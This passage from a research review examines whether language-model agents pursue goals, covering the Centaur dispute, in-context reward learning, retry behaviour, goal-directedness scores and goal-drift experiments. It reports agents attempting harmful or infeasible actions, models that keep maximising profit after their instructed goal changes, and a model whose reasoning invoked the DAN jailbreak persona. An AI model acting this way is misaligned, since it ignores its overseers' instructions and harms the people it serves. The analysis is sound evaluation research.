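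The size of the interaction is also a poor measure of how much an agent plans. An agent that strictly followed the reward-as-cue rule would always stay after common wins and rare losses and always switch otherwise, producing the largest possible interaction. A planner that takes several past trials into account would score lower. GPT-4 may therefore have outscored people because its choices were more regular or depended more heavily on the latest trial. The effect of the reasoning prompts is more suggestive of planning, since a model that writes out its reasoning can work through the transitions, but it could also state a simple rule and follow it more consistently.

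### The dispute over Centaur

More recently, researchers have asked whether a language model that predicts people's choices on this task works the way people do. Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. In 2025 they presented the resulting model, Centaur, as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Centaur predicted people's choices on the two-step task well, even when the story involved magic carpets instead of spaceships. When it played the game itself, its runs ranged from almost entirely model-free to almost entirely planning, as people's do.

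Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that this success is weak evidence about mechanism, because Centaur was trained to match human choices and should be expected to match them closely. The same argument applies to the signature. People show a mixture of the two effects, so a system trained to imitate people should show it too, whether or not it also imitates the process people use.

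Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose models, without Centaur's special training, could predict people's choices equally well. They gave five models retrieved text about the task's rewards and had them predict 300 human decisions. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the person's choice.

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
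|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieved text | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieved text | 0.55 | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 with retrieved text | 0.58 | 56% |
| Mixture of planning and stored values | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |

The experiment does not establish that general-purpose models can match Centaur using only the information available to people. The retrieved text included information about the current trial's reward, which a person choosing would not yet have had. Without it, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, barely better than a coin flip. A less serious problem is that the researchers estimated the general-purpose models' probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from its output. They caution against treating the scores as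 equivalent.

The argument about mechanism does not depend on that experiment. But Da Pelo and colleagues go further and score Centaur as lacking a planning mechanism, partly because it has no explicit table of transitions. That conclusion does not follow either, since a network could store the transitions in its weights.

Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity in people doing the task better than the original Llama model's did. Da Pelo and colleagues replied by asking general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. The answers correlated with real recordings at up to 0.93, but the prompt had included an example of a typical pattern, and the models may largely have reproduced it. This shows how easily a high correlation can arise, but it does not repeat the Centaur analysis, which used the model's internal activity.

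### What the signature leaves open

After the correction for correct choices, a positive interaction is good evidence against a learner that only stores one value for each first choice. But it does not distinguish among a reward-as-cue rule, a latent-state agent, a successor representation and a planner. Only the last two choose an action because of where they expect it to lead, so a positive interaction alone does not establish a goal in the outcome-representing sense. In the predictive sense, the differences may hardly matter while the transitions stay fixed, because "it is trying to reach the better room" predicts a latent-state agent's choices about as well as a planner's.

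*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Gläscher and colleagues that comes closer to isolating planning. People first learned thoroughly where each first choice led. The experimenters then told them what the second-step outcomes were worth. As in a devaluation test without feedback, people could choose well straight away only if they knew where each choice led. They did choose well at first, but their reliance on planning declined quickly over the trials.

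The same procedure could work on a language model if the experimenter gave the options arbitrary names and announced the values only after the model had seen where each option leads. A model using a successor representation would still pass, so the experimenter would also need to swap where the options lead, as in the earlier example with two corridors.

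## What carries improvement when a language model tries again

In the two-step task the payoffs keep changing, so an agent has to keep adjusting. Developers more often give a language-model agent the same task again, with a record of its earlier attempts in its input, and find that it does better. Its results could improve because it gets more chances, because an outside checker picks out its best answer, because almost any related text in the input helps, or because it imitates how people in its training text respond to failure. They could also improve because the model saw its failure and is now trying harder to succeed, which is the explanation people naturally give. An experimenter can test each of the other four with a suitable control.

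### Learning from a score

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) had language models repeat a task with only numerical scores as feedback. Each new prompt contained the model's earlier answers, with a number labelled "Reward" after each answer or step. In the main version, the model was also told, alternately, to give an answer unlike the earlier ones and to give one that would score higher. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, because the model is supposed to learn from the rewards in its input.

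In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. It had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and was never told whether an answer was correct. GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards by estimating after each step, under a separate prompt, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| Written reflection after each attempt (Reflexion) | 44% |
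| Written self-criticism after each attempt (Self-Refine) | 47% |
| Independent attempts, with the true answer picking the best | 49% |
| Earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt | 90% |

For the methods with repeated attempts, these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. So 90% is not the success rate on the fiftieth attempt, and a user without an answer key would not know which of the 50 answers to trust. Independent attempts were scored the same way and solved only about half the problems, so extra chances alone can't explain the gain. Variety alone can't either, since the model did worse when the researchers gave it no rewards and only asked for answers unlike the earlier ones.

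It is harder to tell whether the model used the rewards to choose which attempts to build on. Performance fell when every reward was zero, but those zeros also marked every attempt as worthless. Random or reversed rewards would be a better control. Song and colleagues randomised the rewards only in a separate analysis of attention heads, the parts of a network that control how strongly earlier text affects the next word. In 597 of the 2,048 heads examined in Qwen3-32B, attention to an answer correlated with its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The network therefore responds to the rewards, but it may not use them to write better answers.

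*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the stronger control with six models on four benchmarks. Reversing, randomising or removing the rewards hardly changed how much the models improved, even when the prompt told them to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts worked as well as real ones. The paper concludes that the models were doing ordinary in-context learning, not reinforcement learning.

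This is strong evidence that the models were not trying to maximise the reward, since reversed rewards should have misled them if they were. It is weaker evidence that they were not trying to solve the task. A model that can check its own arithmetic doesn't need the score, and a person solving a puzzle might also ignore a misleading score. The results with shuffled records are harder to explain this way, because if a model improves by working out what went wrong last time, scrambling the record should hinder it.

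Song and colleagues' best evidence that rewards can matter comes from a task in which the model could not check its own answers. GPT-4.1 mini saw the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The reward reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent answers. Only the rewards carried information about the real abstracts, so they probably account for at least part of the gain. However, the reward did not penalise extra words, so the model could also have raised its score by writing longer abstracts.

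### Training early attempts to explore

GPT-4.1 had no special training for this procedure. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to make use of repeated attempts, much as Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained the maze model. Their method, LaMer, allows up to three attempts at a task, and the model writes a reflection after each failure. An action in the first attempt earns credit for what happens in all three:

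G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃

Here g₁ is the reward still to come in the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the second and third. If a win is worth 1, a failed first attempt followed by a win on the second earns 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give it nothing.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the same model trained on single attempts, using the same total number of training attempts. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online shop).

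| Task and training | Solved within one attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, single attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, single attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

After three attempts, LaMer leads by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On MineSweeper and Webshop it is behind on the first attempt, as one would expect if it gives up some early wins to gather information. LaMer also did better on types of household task it wasn't trained on. For example, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for the model trained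 on single attempts.

LaMer's improvement on MineSweeper could plausibly come from extra chances alone. If it had a 44.1% chance of winning on every board at each attempt and learned nothing between attempts, it would win 1 − 0.559² = 69% of boards within two attempts and 1 − 0.559³ = 83% within three, which is more than it actually won. But boards differ in difficulty, so the ones it failed were probably harder than average, and it may still have played them better the second time, though we can't tell from the totals.

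Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's attempts vary more than those of the model trained on single attempts. A model that plays a board much the same way each time gains little from extra tries, so LaMer might have outperformed the other model even with no memory of its failures. Erasing LaMer's memory between attempts would show how much the memory contributes. The researchers did vary what the memory contained, and LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles with its written reflections alone and 34.8% with the raw records alone. But they trained a separate model for each version, so some of the difference may have arisen in training.

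If the credit rule worked as intended, LaMer explores early because exploring led to later wins, which gives it a goal in the historical sense. But rewards used in training need the same control as rewards in a prompt, because language models can improve even when their training rewards are random. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the model OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, yet one improved more than the other. Luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain that difference, so it must come from the models. Training on random tokens with no hint of the task produced little improvement. Gains from random rewards don't depend on success, so they don't give a model a goal of succeeding, even in the historical sense. Training LaMer with random rewards would show how much of its improvement doesn't depend on success.

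### Lessons for new tasks

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026), one copy of the model Qwen2.5-7B works through a batch of three or five tasks, with only one attempt at each. A second copy, the reflector, reads the records and writes new instructions for the next batch, which contains different tasks. The researchers trained the reflector by rewarding instructions that helped the first copy when it replayed the old batch. They then tested the reflector on kinds of task it had not trained on.

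With batches of three, the original instructions led to success on 13.3% of tasks that involved cooling an object. An untrained reflector raised this to 42.4% and a trained one to 49.2%. On tasks that involved moving two objects, the figures were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%.

These results relied partly on an outside checker. In each run the reflector wrote ten sets of instructions, and the researchers scored each set on the same fixed group of tasks and reported the best score. Even if the instructions never changed, the ten scores would differ by chance and the best would be above average. For the two-object tasks, the original instructions' scores had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 27.7 + 1.54 × 6.5 ≈ 38%. Picking the best score could therefore explain all of the untrained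 reflector's improvement on those tasks, but it less easily explains the trained reflector's 42.5%. On the cooling tasks the same calculation gives about 20%, far below either reflector's score. Scoring the winning instructions on fresh tasks would remove this bias.

It is also unclear how much the reflector's advice depends on the records. In one cooling task, it advised the agent to consider the fridge. A language model could give that advice without reading any records. The experimenters could test for this dependence by giving the reflector records of unrelated tasks.

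In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4o agent wrote notes after each web-browsing task and read them before later ones. Its success rate on 812 tasks rose from 24.3% to 33.2%. The notes included the addresses of particular pages and what each page was useful for, which the model is less likely to have known beforehand.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

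If an agent chooses actions for their results, a record of a failed action should usually make it less likely to repeat that action. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this in six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in a simulated office, writing calls to tools such as a calendar and a contact list. When a call fails, agent software normally adds the call and its error message to the model's input. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the failed call before and after this addition.

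After a call failed, all six models became more likely to write it again. The failed call's average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always wrote their most probable next word, they wrote that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. In one model, SmolLM2-360M, the natural logarithm of the call's probability rose by 16.08 with this neutral message and by a further 2.54 with the real error message. Most of the effect therefore came from having the call in the input, which accounted for 83% of it across the models. Replacing the error with a false report of success led to the same conclusion. In a second test, on faulty Python programs, real error messages did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the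 faulty code, but having the code in the input raised that likelihood by much more.

Gumaan also let a model with about half a billion parameters work through 24 tasks on its own, and changed what happened after each failure.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error stay in the input | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
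| A description of the failure replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| Software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| Call and error disappear from the input | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the failed attempt worked worst because it gave the model the same input that had produced the mistake. The model always wrote its most probable output, so it repeated the mistake. An independent retry needs some randomness to be useful.

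In one task the model had to convert a distance and save the result to a file. It did the conversion, then wrote the same invalid call five times in a row. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model kept the call and began adding pieces of the error message to it. Thorndike's kitten, by contrast, kept trying different movements until one opened the door.

These results may not carry over to large models. In each model family Gumaan compared, the larger model showed a weaker effect, and nobody has measured the effect in the leading models. But retries can interfere with each other in stronger systems too. Gumaan cites Yang's analysis of a software repair benchmark, in which treating attempts as independent overestimates the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

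No single experiment controlled for every rival explanation.

| Study | Independent retries | Outside selection removed | False or shuffled feedback | Test for imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Partly, by also plotting each attempt's own score | Zero rewards only, except in the attention analysis | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Not for LaMer without its memory | No, any success within three attempts counts | No | No |
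| Shalev and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Gumaan | Clean restarts, but without randomness | Nothing to remove | Neutral messages and false reports of success | No |

### Imitating people who try again

A language model's training text contains many people who fail, work out why and try something else, in debugging logs, corrected homework and forum posts about puzzles. If a model continues the record of a failed attempt as such texts usually continue, it will write a new attempt, and often a better one. The maze model wrote that this time it would explore right instead, as a person in such a text might.

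Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation, meaning that the model gives the response its training text makes likely for the input. They discuss claims that language models have psychiatric states, but claims about effort or determination face the same problem. In one of their examples, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose from low to high if it read a story about a traumatic event beforehand, and rose less if a relaxation text followed the story. GPT-4 may have been in a state resembling anxiety, or it may have given the answers that such stories make likely.

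Schulz and Scheuber propose using forecasts to test for extrapolation. The experimenter shows the same input to at least two language models from other developers, which were trained on much of the same public text but don't share the tested model's weights. These models predict the result separately for a person who reads the input and for a model that does. If they correctly predict the direction and size of the change, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of familiar text. If they miss a change that persists over repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look for its cause inside the tested model.

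For the anxiety experiment, three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in scores. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four models, two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study, scores had also fallen after the neutral control, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this fall did not reappear. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber count neither result as evidence of anxiety. A forecast can also be wrong because of problems with the forecasting itself, such as sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

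In an experiment on retrying, the forecasting models would read a failed attempt with its feedback and predict how the next attempt would go. They would probably predict the improvement that Song and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found. Other results seem harder to predict from text about people. We would expect a person whose best answers received the worst scores to give worse answers later, yet Kwon and colleagues found that reversing the rewards made almost no difference. Seeing a command fail can also make a model more likely to repeat it, but few people would respond that way. If the forecasts missed these results, imitation of how people respond to feedback would explain them poorly, and a simpler effect of having the text in the input would be more likely.

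### Told copies and personas

A forecasting model can read another model's input but not its weights, so forecasting does not work for behaviour that comes from training. For such cases, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of the training in its input.

A told copy for LaMer would be the original Qwen3-4B, told that its training had rewarded early exploration. If the copy explored and improved as much as LaMer, we could not distinguish LaMer's behaviour from what a description alone can produce. If it did not, training would have produced something that the description did not. This second conclusion holds only if the copy can use such a description on some other task, since a small model may fail to use any description. Even then, reading about training may affect a model differently from being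 trained.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they prompted the untrained model to reflect after each failure. It solved only 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 55.9% for LaMer, so a prompt to reflect is not enough to reproduce LaMer's results. But the prompt did not describe LaMer's training, and Schulz's experiment with paired copies also had no copy that was given such a description.

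A told copy also doesn't rule out that training strengthened a persona, which is a character that a model can play because its training text showed how such characters talk and think. Schulz and Scheuber cite a model that other researchers rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its written reasoning began to mention DAN more often, a character users had invented to get models to drop their safety rules. Rewards for success over several attempts might similarly strengthen the persona of a patient problem-solver.

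Experimenters can test this by telling an untrained copy to play the character and checking whether it behaves like the trained model. They can also remove the trained model's feature for the character and check whether the behaviour remains. If LaMer stopped exploring once they removed its problem-solver character, its exploration would depend on that character. The model could still have a goal in the predictive sense, but the attribution might fail as soon as a prompt called up a different character.

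### The audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber looked for such tests in 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them. No study of a text-trained machine had used a forecast or a told copy to exclude extrapolation, so it remained untested in 27 studies. Extrapolation did not need to be excluded in nine others, because either the agents had never trained on text or the input was the same in every condition. The remaining seven measured models as they were, without trying to produce a state.

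In thirteen studies, the data supported an explanation other than a process that models share with people. In twelve of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Prompts can also suggest the behaviour that an experiment is looking for. In a study of chatbots betting on a losing slot machine, half of the prompts mentioned possible hidden patterns, and the reasoning that researchers scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts.

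Two language models did the coding for the audit, and no human has checked it. The models agreed on how to classify 41 of the studies. The audit selected studies for their psychiatric content, so it does not measure how often research on goals or retrying has the same gap.

### What a matching forecast leaves open

A model that really pursued success would also tend to do better on its second attempt, as the forecasting models would predict. Schulz and Scheuber make this point about psychiatric states, arguing that a match does not show that the machine lacks the process, because a machine with it would give the same answers.

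Bayes' rule makes the point exact. To update the odds between two explanations, an observer multiplies them by how probable each explanation made the result:

new odds = old odds × P(result | pursuit) / P(result | imitation)

Suppose the observer starts at even odds between pursuit and imitation, and improvement has a probability of 0.9 under both. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so observing improvement leaves the odds even. If another result has a probability of 0.9 under pursuit but 0.3 under imitation, observing it moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of pursuit.

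The two explanations can also both be true. To continue a story about a skilled problem-solver convincingly, a model may have to work out which action would solve the problem. If it writes that action because it expects the action to work, it has a goal in the outcome-representing sense, even though it learned to do this by predicting text. Imitation more directly challenges attributions in the historical sense, because text prediction rewards matching the text whether or not the people in it succeed. It hardly affects attributions in the predictive sense, as long as "it is trying to solve the task" still best predicts what the model does next.

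Pursuit and imitation are hard to tell apart by their results, because a capable forecasting model can often work out what would succeed and predict that a person would do it. Schulz and Scheuber therefore expect behavioural tests to be of little use where text already describes the process well. They recommend changing something inside the model while keeping its input the same, since extrapolation from the input then predicts no difference. Another option is to study systems that have never trained on text, such as the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task. Imitation of people in text cannot explain how that network adapted from trial to trial, though a simple rule about rooms and rewards still can.

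## Persistence and the full use of capability

A success rate does not distinguish an agent that cannot do a task from one that could but does not make the effort. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent's performance varied with grid size and the number of obstacles, though it was always instructed to reach the goal square. It would be odd to conclude that the agent pursued the square less in a crowded grid. One way to address this problem is to compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve.

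In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as an agent's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

### Performance relative to ability

Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return).

The return is the total reward in a trial, averaged over many trials. The random return is what an agent would get by acting at random. The full-capability return is what this particular agent would get if it fully used its abilities.

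Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Block heights range evenly from 5 to 10 cm, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The model measures blocks well enough to reach 17.0 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.75.

An agent that always found the two tallest blocks would average 17.5 cm. Compared with that agent, the model would score only 0.6, because its measurement errors would count as a lack of effort. Under Everitt's formula, the model would score 1 if its towers averaged 17.0 cm, even though taller towers were possible. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its ability.

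The result depends heavily on the estimate of ability. If the researchers had estimated the full-capability return at 16.5 cm, the same towers would have scored 1.

### Four tasks with blocks

The models worked in a text simulation with three, four or five blocks, typing commands to measure, pick up and stack them. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The models were told that repeated measurements would help and that there was no limit on them.

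| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
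| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

In the last two tasks, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the simulation had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To estimate ability on the first task, the researchers asked each model only to measure the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. Each simulation took the blocks from a real trial, added one of the model's recorded errors to each height, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and recorded their true combined height. The average of these combined heights is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully for the tower as it did when measuring was its only task. The simulations for the other tasks also used the number of arrangements a model could list, its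 mistakes in evaluating and choosing them, and its building errors.

Everitt and colleagues tested three GPT models, three Gemini models and two Claude models in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times, with different random seeds, on every task and subtask at each number of blocks. They discarded runs that a model failed to finish within a set number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but discarding them could make a small model that tended to drift off task without finishing look better than it was.

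### Too few measurements

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks with unknown heights, but the researchers could not rule out full use.

Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but it built the tower without taking more, and the tower was poor.

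A single measurement is often not enough. If a model measures two blocks that are 9.0 and 8.5 cm high once each, the shorter one will look taller about 34% of the time. This falls to 18% with five measurements of each block and 4% with twenty. Taking few measurements would be reasonable if the models still chose the right blocks, but most did not.

The score can rank models differently than their success on a task would. On the plan-and-execute task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but scored very high, because they built about as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was the only task but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower.

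The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the tasks all involve the same simulated blocks and share several subtasks. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

Adding "Really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers on the information-gathering task, but the model still performed well below its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such messages on five models, none newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Discouraging messages reliably led to shorter and worse answers, while encouraging ones, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped some models and not others. One discouraging message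 included the words "no point in trying hard", and a model that does less after reading this may simply be treating it as an instruction.

### Do the subtasks show full ability?

The method assumes that a short subtask requires less goal-directedness than the whole task. If a model also takes too few measurements when measuring is its only job, the researchers will underestimate its ability. For example, a model that could build a 17.4 cm tower might be equally careless in the subtask and the whole task. The simulation would then predict towers of 16.5 cm, and the model would build towers of that height and score 1.

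Everitt and colleagues reply that if the assumption were false, either the models would have scored 1 throughout or input length would explain their drop in performance. Language models often do worse with long inputs, and a larger task produces more text. To test whether length explained the drop, the researchers had the Gemini models estimate each height in turn and then build, all in one conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length does not fully explain the drop.

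This is good evidence that the models used more of their capability on the subtasks than on the same work within a larger task, but not that they used all of it on the subtasks. A score below 1 is therefore more informative than a score of 1.

A low score could also mean that the model misjudged how precise its estimates needed to be. The subtask tells the model to concentrate on one height, whereas in the larger task it has to decide for itself how much precision it needs. That judgment is also an ability, and none of the subtasks tests it. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always understood that they should measure first and then consider arrangements, but this doesn't show that the models knew when to stop measuring.

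Later studies on other tasks suggest that some newer models still gather too little information. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two other agents, one better than the other. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. But models differ a good deal. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) compares five models and reports that GPT-5 mini spent far more of its early steps scanning and measuring than the others did. It also tended to finish in fewer steps with higher scores, though it did not always have the highest success rate.

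### Trying again and measuring again

Researchers can test an agent's persistence without estimating its ability. Tolman at first treated persistence alone as enough to attribute purpose, but later also required docility. Everitt and colleagues used two tests of persistence to check their main score.

In the first, a model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell once it reached a height the researchers had chosen. The model could then stop or start over. In one run, a version of GPT-4 wrote, after its tower fell at five blocks, that the strong winds might make a tower impossible, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at eleven blocks. The model wrote that it was determined to complete the task, then stacked all 15. Models that scored higher on the main tasks generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

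A model could be strongly committed to building the tower and still stop. After the tower fell, the model was told in a message that strong winds had caused the fall and made building very difficult, and that it could stop. If it expected the tower to fall again, it would have little reason to continue.

The second test counted how many measurements a model took in the height-estimation task, where each new measurement helps less than the last. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after sixteen. Psychologists give people similar tasks and measure motivation by when someone gives up. Ranking the models by their median number of measurements gave much the same order as the main score, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

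A model stuck in a loop also looks persistent, as Everitt and colleagues concede, so the test does not separate habit from deliberation. They reported medians to limit the effect of a few very long runs, but this does not explain why a model keeps measuring in a typical run. Their printed examples include three runs of this task, one each with a discouraging, a neutral and an encouraging prompt, and the model took exactly five measurements in all three. In another example with a neutral prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three. A few runs prove little, but models may stop after a usual number of measurements.

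### Persistence that does not help

Continuing can also work against the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave models a game in which players fill fishing nets. Each net holds one kind of animal, and a player who switches to another kind loses what is already in the net. The number of each animal available keeps changing, so switching is often worth the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, just once in each, and filled fewer nets than people did. GPT-5 also kept its choices longer than people did and filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with their 38.6. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, switched too readily and filled only 20.1.

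Agents may also persist at something impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tests agents on tasks for which they lack a necessary tool, and reports that even GPT-5.5, the best model at recognising such tasks, carried on 23.5% of the time. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, scores what an agent sets out to do separately from what it completes. On average, agents set out to do the task regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of cases. Two small models looked more restrained than they were because they lacked the ability to complete more than about a fifth of these harmful or pointless actions.

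A better test of persistence would count progress and repetition separately. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find between 10 and 100 different items in a collection of software files. A program checked every submission and gave no credit for repeats. They also varied the software that ran the model.

| What the software does | GPT-4.1 mini, tasks completed | GPT-5.4, tasks completed |
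|---|---|---|
| Lets the model stop when it chooses | 3% | 31% |
| Prevents it from stopping early | 8% | 47% |
| Also tracks its progress and removes repeats | 72% | 69% |

Preventing GPT-4.1 mini from stopping barely helped, because about 87% of its submissions were repeats. Its main problem was keeping track of what it had done. Its success rose greatly when software did the tracking, but the software also did part of the task, such as moving repeated searches on to the next page. In a separate test, two commercial coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100.

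An agent's persistence may come from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), that software sends an agent back to work up to six times if it stops before finishing. Someone who saw only the resulting work might credit the model with the persistence.

### Goal drift

A long task also gives an agent time to depart from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They tested for it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input, set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The high-emission stocks grew much faster, so the model could not serve both goals.

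Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy investors. These messages all favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

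When the prompt simply stated the goal, average drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other. Some of the drift under the simpler prompt may have come from how the models interpreted their instructions, since a fund manager could reasonably take investors' complaints as evidence of the fund's goals.

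In a harder version, the model was told to minimise emissions, but first to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to notice that the fund had passed this mark, switch goals and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some of its old stocks.

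Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause by replacing the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell considerably, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies, much as small models repeat a call that has just failed. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

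Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters when they gave an explicit prompt to models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, with its drift recorded in their input, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order, so the effect depends on the task.

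In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on maximising profits, so "it is trying to maximise profits" predicted their behaviour well both before and after the change. An observer who thought they pursued profits because the prompt told them to would have wrongly predicted that they would switch to the new goal.

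### Aims other than the assigned one

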